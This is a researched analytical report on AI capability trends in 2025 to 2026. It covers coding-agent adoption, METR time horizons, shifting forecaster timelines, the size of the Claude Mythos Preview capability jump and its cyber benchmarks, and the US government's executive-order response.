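Given this explanation, pessimists could also reasonably argue that developers would not be able to expand reinforcement learning so quickly for long. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the pre-training budget to 100% in eight months. Epoch expected developers to return to larger training runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

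### Karpathy changes his mind

The pessimism lasted into the autumn. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that people found AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) too unreliable to use for anything. Guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast argued that AI couldn't do important jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continuously from experience or improved in some other major way. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work.

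Two months later Karpathy tried the newest coding agents. He wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared them to a powerful alien tool that somebody had handed out. His October verdict was about agents in general and the December one was about programming, so the two are not quite opposites, but they show how quickly a specialist's view of the technology could change.

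According to Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, tens of thousands of programmers had the same experience that December. They found that they could hand over substantial projects and leave the model alone. They were mostly using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model edit files, run programs and test its own work. Claude Code had already been on sale for about half a year, so the tool itself doesn't explain the timing. Wiblin had just finished a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and now describes it as perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

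Customers' spending suggests this was more than excitement. By early February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Between December and July, the rental price of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50%, although the cost of a given amount of computing had been falling by about 30% a year for a decade. Chip shortages also pushed the price up, but few companies would have paid the higher price if the agents had been useless.

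### What the scores showed

The ECI showed nothing unusual about Opus 4.5, except that it was rather low. The horizons below are METR's.

| Model | Released | ECI | ECI trend on that date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | About 12 hours |

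Opus 4.5 scored more than four points below the ECI trend, which put it nearly four months behind, and even the top of its 90% interval was below the trend line. The highest scores in those weeks were from Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), and neither was more than slightly above trend. Someone who followed only the ECI would have had no reason that winter to revise their view of the pace of progress.

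The time horizon, which measures software work, rose much faster. In mid-November METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and described it as on trend. Opus 4.5 then reached almost five hours. From o3's horizon in April, a doubling every seven months would have given about 3 hours 10 minutes by late November, and a doubling every four months about 5 hours 25 minutes. The Opus 4.5 measurement fell between the two, and its confidence interval included both. Opus 4.5 was therefore well ahead of METR's original trend but not ahead of the faster trend that began in 2024.

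### A threshold for delegation

No company had announced a new method that could explain the change, and nobody had solved the problems Patel's guests had described. Wiblin attributes the change to a threshold effect. He argues that more data and compute had reduced the chance of a mistake at each step, which matters greatly in a long task, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself.

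A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose that explaining a task and checking the result take half as long as doing it, and that the programmer has to do the whole task anyway if the agent fails. Delegating a two-hour task then takes the programmer an hour whether or not the agent succeeds, and saves two hours if it does. Delegating therefore saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. The success rates here come from METR's fitted curves.

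| Model | Success on a two-hour task | Average time saved by delegating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44% | −7 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15 minutes |

The success rate rises by about ten percentage points from each model to the next. A programmer would lose time with o3, barely notice a benefit with GPT-5 and save 15 minutes with Opus 4.5. Under these assumptions, it is worth delegating any task shorter than the model's 50% horizon, so the longest task worth delegating also rose from just over two hours with GPT-5 to almost five with Opus 4.5. To programmers who had tried agents in the summer and given up, this change would have seemed sudden.

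But METR's results don't fit the simplest version of the explanation. If every step has the same small chance of ruining the task, halving that chance should double the length of task a model can complete at any success rate. The 50% horizon did double between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 32 minutes at 80%. On these figures, Opus 4.5 improved on GPT-5 mainly on long tasks, which suggests that it was better at recovering from mistakes, not just less likely to make them.

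The 80% figures are weak evidence because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figures, and METR had few long tasks. Programmers also reported that the model no longer made clumsy mistakes in the first five minutes, which suggests that it became more reliable on short tasks too. The threshold explanation doesn't depend on errors falling at every step, because a model that notices a failed test and fixes the problem also becomes worth delegating to at some point.

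### Were the new models above expectation?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose earlier forecasts had been too optimistic about 2025, thought the new models were better than the trend had implied. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both significantly above his expectations. He made little of this at first, because some releases are bound to be larger than others, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations too.

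This can be checked against Greenblatt's own forecast from August 2025, when he expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives roughly three and a half hours at the release of Opus 4.5 and just under five hours at the release of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was higher, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was more than double the forecast, and even the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, was above it. Without the publicly available tasks, which models may have seen in training, Opus 4.6 still reached more than seven hours.

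A forecaster who already believed in a four-month doubling would have been less surprised. Starting from GPT-5, that trend predicts a time horizon of about four and a quarter hours for Opus 4.5 and six and a half for Opus 4.6. So each of the rival explanations fits a different model better. Opus 4.5 could have felt like a leap without any jump in ability, while Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of trend in programming, though METR couldn't measure well by how much. Both models were below trend on general ability.

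Greenblatt's main new evidence came from much larger projects. He wrote software to coordinate several AI agents and gave them two programming projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. The code quality was low, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects and fell short of it in others.

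The results of these projects were easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. For tasks that were easy to check and required few new ideas, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon at between a month and several years, about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had previously expected a fourfold difference.

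Greenblatt found much less progress elsewhere. On a difficult AI research task, the agents made as much progress as a skilled person would in a few days to just over a week, mostly through small adjustments. They were poor at choosing ideas and often judged bad work to be good. He thought this kind of judgment was improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks, which would also help explain why programmers saw a revolution that didn't show up in a broad index.

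This partly reconciles his view with Wiblin's. Cheap automatic checks make delegating easier, which brings the threshold closer, and also give developers a reward for reinforcement learning. AI companies had also made coding agents their top priority. AI had therefore probably improved faster at programming than in general, and had also reached the point where the improvement mattered.

### Forecasters through the swing

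At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5, he lowered this to 15%, and lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, because the large jump he had thought possible in 2025 hadn't come. He calculated that if the length of tasks models could complete doubled every 170 days, they would need four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% success, and he expected full automation to take longer. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run.

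By March 2026 his estimate for the same date was about 26%, so in little more than a year it had fallen ten points and returned to its original level. He made both revisions in response to evidence. Events in 2025 had ruled out some of the fastest scenarios, and that winter's models had made others more plausible. But a reader who saw only one of the announcements would have been misled about how much had changed.

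The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, also shifted its forecasts and then shifted them back. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes how the forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed over time. The table shows the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

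| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates are derived from the group's statement that both forecasts had moved earlier by about a year and a half. These forecasts are not independent of Greenblatt's. Kokotajlo made his August revision after a conversation with Greenblatt, and he publicly recommended Greenblatt's analysis. Several well-known forecasters who move in the same direction in the same month may be partly responding to one another.

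On 30 December 2025, five weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, the group presented a new mathematical model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Very little of the change came from new data. With Lifland's estimates and the faster-than-exponential version of the old model, the difference was about five years:

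- about two years because AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding, partly because the group fixed a bug and allowed for diminishing returns
- about one year because the old model had ignored the compute that researchers need for experiments
- about one year because the group now expected slower growth in compute and staff
- about one year from other revised estimates, of which 0.6 came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected

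So the new measurements accounted for roughly an eighth of the delay. The model used 80% horizons, so it also didn't take into account Opus 4.5's good result at 50%. Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his intuition that full automation of coding was less than five years away. He mostly went with the model but gave his intuition some weight.

Newspapers overstated the change. *AI 2027* had used 2027 because it was roughly the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. Several articles compared the old most likely year with the new model's median, and some attributed to Kokotajlo a date based on Lifland's estimates.

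In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change came partly from new data, including METR's results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and partly from METR's revised set of tasks and a fresh look at older results. Together these led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

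Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AI would need from three years to one, because of the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The new figure reflected his judgment of what the model could do and was not derived from a measurement. A plain exponential that starts from a half-hour horizon gives an estimate of the effect. Reaching three working years takes about 13.6 doublings, or 75 months at the old pace and 54 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about six more months. The group's real model is more complicated and moved his date by only about a year and a half, but the simple estimate suggests that impressions contributed roughly a quarter of the change.

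In its next update, in mid-2026, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. It had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, so it added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date.

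### The stall as a political argument

Officials used GPT-5 as evidence sooner than most forecasters did. On 9 August, two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people worried about a rapid takeoff had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, but the leading models were clustering at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now "effectively proven wrong".

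Sacks was right about the clustering. The best models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were within six ECI points of one another that month, or about five months of progress. But GPT-5 couldn't refute the takeoff scenario, because *AI 2027* didn't predict that AI would take over AI research before 2027. The release did make the fastest versions of the scenario less likely, as Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both accepted. Greenblatt lowered his probability only from 25% to 15%, and he raised it back after seeing the evidence of the following winter.

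States continued to regulate AI despite the perceived stall. On 29 September 2025, when pessimism about AI progress was near its height, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. The content of the bills and the negotiations over them probably influenced the governors' decisions more than the mood about AI progress did.

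The Trump administration was trying to prevent such laws. On 11 December the president signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's main arguments were that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and that the United States had to stay ahead of its rivals. Programmers were already enthusiastic about Opus 4.5 by then, but neither argument depended on AI progress having stalled.

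## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: how large the jump was

On 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. By mid-June, estimates of how far the model was ahead of trend ranged from less than a month to seven months. Much of the disagreement arose because analysts tested different versions of the model on different skills and compared the results with different trends.

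### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, with up to $100 million of free usage (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

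Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the skills that help defenders repair software would also help attackers. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its tests, says the company's formal safety policy did not require this decision. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

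People formed their impressions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5 by using them. Almost nobody could use Mythos Preview, so its reputation depended on Anthropic's account, reports from the partners and a few outside tests. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, quotes the nonprofit 80,000 Hours calling it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". The British institute AISI concluded, more cautiously, that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so it couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

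### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses Epoch's method but adds a large number of internal benchmarks. The calculation covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's because few models have results on both the internal and the external benchmarks.

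Anthropic later fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it:

5.8 points ÷ 13.6 points a year = 0.43 years, or about 5 months

The trend line keeps rising between releases, so the 5.8 points don't include the 2.3 points that Anthropic would normally have gained in the two months since Opus 4.6. Some commentators counted from the previous model instead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same jump as about six months of progress in two, which puts the model about four months ahead of trend.

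The estimate is less precise than the division makes it look. When Anthropic recalculated its index in June, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the same margins apply to the 5.8-point lead, the model was between three and nine months ahead. Anthropic calculated the interval by rerunning the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The interval therefore includes some of the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks but none from fitting a trend to only eight models.

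Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look more or less exceptional. Anthropic also used the index to test whether its own progress had sped up, which matters more to the debate about AI-assisted research than to the size of this jump.

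### One or two months ahead of the field

A company can be far ahead of its own trend without being far ahead of its competitors. *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with models from every company, using only public results. Its author estimated a score on Epoch's index in three ways:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's code, with the scores Anthropic had published | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
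| The same, with one flawed coding test replaced and other tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion of Anthropic's index to Epoch's scale | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

These results also fit the trend Epoch published later. Its line for reasoning models reaches about 159.4 on 7 April, so scores of 160.35 and 161.5 would be a little under one month and a little under two months ahead of the trend, respectively.

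Much of the difference between these results and the five months on Anthropic's own index is because Anthropic's earlier models were behind the field, so part of the jump was catching up. Opus 4.5 was about four points below Epoch's trend for all companies, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below it. If Anthropic's own trend was two to four points below the trend for all companies, a model 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend would be roughly two to four points above the overall one. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about one and a half to three and a half months. This comparison is rough because the two indexes have different scales.

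Todd suggests another reason. Anthropic's index probably contains more programming and other work in which a model takes many actions in a row, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. This is plausible, but Todd's comparison can't confirm it. A reader pointed out that the chart Todd took as an outside estimate had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, so both figures came from the same results. They differed because the chart included other companies' models.

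A large improvement on an individual benchmark can also be close to trend. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview raised the record without web search from 46.4% to 56.8%. Scores on that test had been rising so fast that the new record was only 1.2 months ahead of trend. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of varied computer tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. On a test of finding obscure information on the web, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% and Mythos Preview scored 86.9%.

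### Two estimates of its cyber skills

The estimates of cyber ability are much further apart. In May, *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead (90% interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

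The May analysis fitted a separate trend to each cyber test, assuming that the log-odds of success rise linearly over time. It then calculated how far ahead of the trend each model was on each test and took the median. Even the 90th percentile of its range put Mythos Preview only 2.6 months ahead. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI, and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known vulnerability, so the index gives little information about how well models find new ones.

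Many of the early results came from a weaker internal version of the model, which Epoch AI distinguishes from the April version that Anthropic gave to its partners. The early version's cyber scores were very close to GPT-5.5's. Microsoft's published result, which was almost exactly on trend, came from the early version, and AISI's first results, also used in the May analysis, appear to have come from it too. In AISI's first results, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and no model completed a harder simulation. When AISI tested the April version, it completed the harder simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

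Saturated benchmarks hid some of the remaining gap. The May analysis treated the CyberGym test as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which was on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch considers the test essentially saturated. Some of its problems are described too vaguely to solve as intended, so the highest achievable score is below 100%. By July Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because it was saturated.

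In the logistic formula behind these indexes, the difference in ability implied by two scores depends heavily on the maximum possible score. If no model could score above 95%, the gap between 83.1% and 81.8% would represent a small difference in ability. If the maximum were 84%, the same gap would represent a difference more than seven times as large, because GPT-5.5 would have failed about two and a half times as many of the solvable problems as Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody knows the maximum, so CyberGym can't show that the two models were equally good.

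Epoch's estimate is better evidence about the model that partners received, because it includes the April version and newer, harder benchmarks. Much of the measured jump came from two of those benchmarks, along with AISI's simulations and a benchmark that Anthropic built. The seven-month lead is still uncertain, and its interval includes three months, the central estimate for GPT-5.5. The comparison also leaves out cost. At the time of the May analysis, Mythos Preview cost four to five times as much as GPT-5.5 for the same amount of text, so GPT-5.5 might have done better for the same money, at least on the tests where it had tied with the early version of Mythos Preview.

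### Memorised answers and release dates

A model may score well on a public benchmark because the answers were in its training data. This is a particular concern with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview ten months ahead of trend. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some required a function to have a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.

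A model that failed all 82 of those problems could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them. Luck could explain a few of those passes, but 51 are hard to explain without some memorisation. The ten-month lead also arose largely because scores on this test had barely risen for almost a year.

Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main reason for the model's gains. It had asked an AI judge to estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, and found that the improvement remained when it excluded the suspicious cases. But the judge's median probability was higher on SWE-bench Pro (42%) than on SWE-bench Verified (35%), even though SWE-bench Pro is a newer test designed to be harder to memorise and OpenAI had found much less leakage in it. Either the answers to SWE-bench Pro had reached Anthropic's training data, or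 the judge was unreliable. K. Matthew Dupree found in a simulation that an unreliable judge could make a model's gains look genuine even if they all came from memorisation.

Memorisation probably inflated the outside estimate somewhat, but it can't account for most of the model's ability. When the analyst removed SWE-bench Pro, the estimated ECI fell by 0.9 points, or less than a month of progress. Anthropic's internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked onto the web, but the company knows what they contain and may have trained its models on similar tasks.

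The choice of date makes a larger difference. Most trend lines date a model by its public release, but analysts dated Mythos Preview by its announcement because it had no public release. The public first got a comparable model nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Dating Mythos Preview by that release would reduce its lead on Anthropic's own index from five months to three and eliminate its one- or two-month lead over the field.

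If Mythos Preview were dated from the start of internal use on 24 February instead, its lead on Anthropic's index would grow to about six and a half months. But earlier models were also used privately before release, so a fair comparison would need internal dates for all of them. Those dates are better for judging how fast the company was advancing, while public release dates are better for judging what most people could use.

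### More vulnerabilities, but also more money

Outside the benchmarks, companies disclosed far more vulnerabilities than usual. Epoch AI counted those rated high or critical at 21 major organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected the totals to rise further, because organisations often publish a vulnerability some time after finding it.

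These totals depend on both the model's ability and how hard people searched. Anthropic had promised partners up to $100 million of free usage, and OpenAI had started a similar programme. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. To separate ability from spending, researchers would have to test Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

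The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came closest to running such a test. They had searched their code with several AI tools before they got access to Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was noticeably better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs and may have had few flaws left for any tool to find.

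Other partners were more impressed. Amazon's cloud business said that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had helped it strengthen some of its best-tested systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the model to an elite security researcher, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing the leading models in general, including OpenAI's. The startup AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used as examples. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws unaided.

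Mythos Preview's main practical advantage may have been fewer false alarms. Because it is good at exploiting flaws, it can check whether a suspected vulnerability is real before reporting it. In a hypothetical case where a person needs an hour to check each report, raising the share of real reports from one in ten to one in two would cut the average time to confirm a real flaw from ten hours to two. The same staff could then confirm five times as many flaws. A threshold effect like this could increase disclosures even if models had improved only slightly at spotting flaws.

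### How long the lead lasted

Later models show whether this was a one-off jump or a change of pace. If the pace changed, their lead over the old trend line should have kept growing. Anthropic has placed each of its major releases from April to September on its index.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April (limited) | 5.8 points above |
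| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1.0 point above |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | On the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | About as far above as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Above, level with Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Above, by a similar margin |

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7's one-point lead equals less than a month of progress and is within the margin of error. It came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's work, but it is a useful comparison because the same company built it at about the same time. Whatever put Mythos Preview so far ahead had not yet affected Anthropic's other main line of models. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 didn't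 advance beyond Mythos Preview either.

Mythos 5 was the first real test of whether the faster pace would last. It scored 161.3 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points took nine weeks, and the earlier trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. Anthropic's progress had therefore returned almost exactly to its earlier pace, from a higher starting point.

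Progress was similar over the next twelve weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 scores that model at 162.0 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 on the old trend. Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each report, so only scores from the same report are comparable. This recalculation is why Mythos 5's score fell between June and September. Over the two periods, Anthropic's models gained about 5 points. They would have gained 5.5 at the old pace and 11 at twice that pace.

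Anthropic concluded that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest change of pace, but a lasting doubling of the pace looks unlikely on these figures. Epoch's public index also shows no further acceleration, and its best score was slightly below trend by September.

### Was it simply a larger model?

Todd considers an unusually large training run one of the two most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's lead. The other is that the result was partly a fluke or reflected Anthropic catching up. The main evidence about the model's size is its price. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about five times its prices for previous models, which suggests that Mythos Preview was about five times larger.

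A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole jump on Anthropic's index. Across the industry, fivefold annual growth in training compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency are together worth a thirtyfold increase in compute. Suppose that Anthropic used five times as much compute for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, when two months of normal growth would have given 1.3 times as much. The extra factor is 3.8, so the lead would be:

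log 3.8 ÷ log 30 = 0.39 years, or just under 5 months

The result depends on several guesses. The expected lead is about six months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about four months if it improves twelvefold. Training compute may also have grown more or less than model size did. Price is also a weak guide to size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the versions released in November at $8 and $40, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview, and describes them as improvements on earlier models.

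Mythos Preview may have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry. One outside guess was that its training used about 10^27 operations. xAI had used about half that for Grok 4 in July 2025, and at fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27 by April 2026. If the guess is right, Anthropic was catching up in compute as well as in ability, which would explain why Mythos Preview was much further ahead of Anthropic's trend than of the field's.

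The early Opus models support the size explanation. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview's extra ability must have come from its larger size, because Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line. He adds that Anthropic had probably also waited longer than usual between training Mythos Preview and evaluating it.

Opus 5 complicates this argument. In July it became the first Opus model above the old line, with a score of 162.1, which Anthropic considers statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. If size alone explained the jump, the Opus models should have stayed on their old line unless Anthropic had made them much larger too. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on the output of a Mythos model, a common way to pass abilities to a smaller model. It could also have applied new training methods first to Mythos Preview and then to Opus 5.

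Anthropic's explanation is closer to the second possibility. After interviewing its human researchers, it attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances they had made, but it kept the details secret. A one-off advance fits the later scores as well as a one-off increase in size does. The scores fit less well with another possibility Todd raised, that AI was learning general skills for long tasks that would keep speeding up progress. In that case, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 should have moved further above the line.

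A larger training run probably explains much of the jump and its timing, given the price and the ordinary results of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It is unlikely to explain everything, because a model from Anthropic's lower tier had reached the same level by July.

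## How governments responded to Mythos Preview

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing. Ten days after the new order, his administration used a different legal power to restrict two of Anthropic's newer models.

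### From the bank meeting to the signing

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what Mythos Preview could mean for their industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes federal agencies and private companies rushing to get access to the model. The government was in a weak position to ask for access because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

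On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government access to their models for testing before release. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests. The agreements expanded a voluntary programme that already included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

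The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He thought the testing would quite likely extend to every AI company. That evening Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, backed away from the idea, saying the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) adds that a 16-page draft order was circulating that week. It covered cybersecurity, federal contracting, open-weight models (which anyone can download) and a review of the most capable systems before release.

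Trump planned to sign an order at a ceremony with technology executives on 21 May, but called off the signing at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Executives and David Sacks had objected to the draft. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still had influence there.

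The main change over the next twelve days was a cut in how long the government could have a model before the company shared it more widely, from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30 in the signed order. CSIS found the two texts otherwise largely similar.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks a larger role. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period, an agreement to cover only advanced models, and a voluntary scheme when others wanted a mandatory one. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. But according to CSIS, the scheme in the leaked May draft was already voluntary, so any push for a mandatory one either failed before that draft or came too late to appear in it. The 90-day period is the clearest example of a provision that industry and its allies got removed.

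### What the order says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber tasks, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

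The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got a comparable model. If the government had first had it for 30 days, the whole process would have taken about three months. The order also gives the NSA no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

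Most of the remaining provisions concern defence. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Under the order, officials must help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves, and the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

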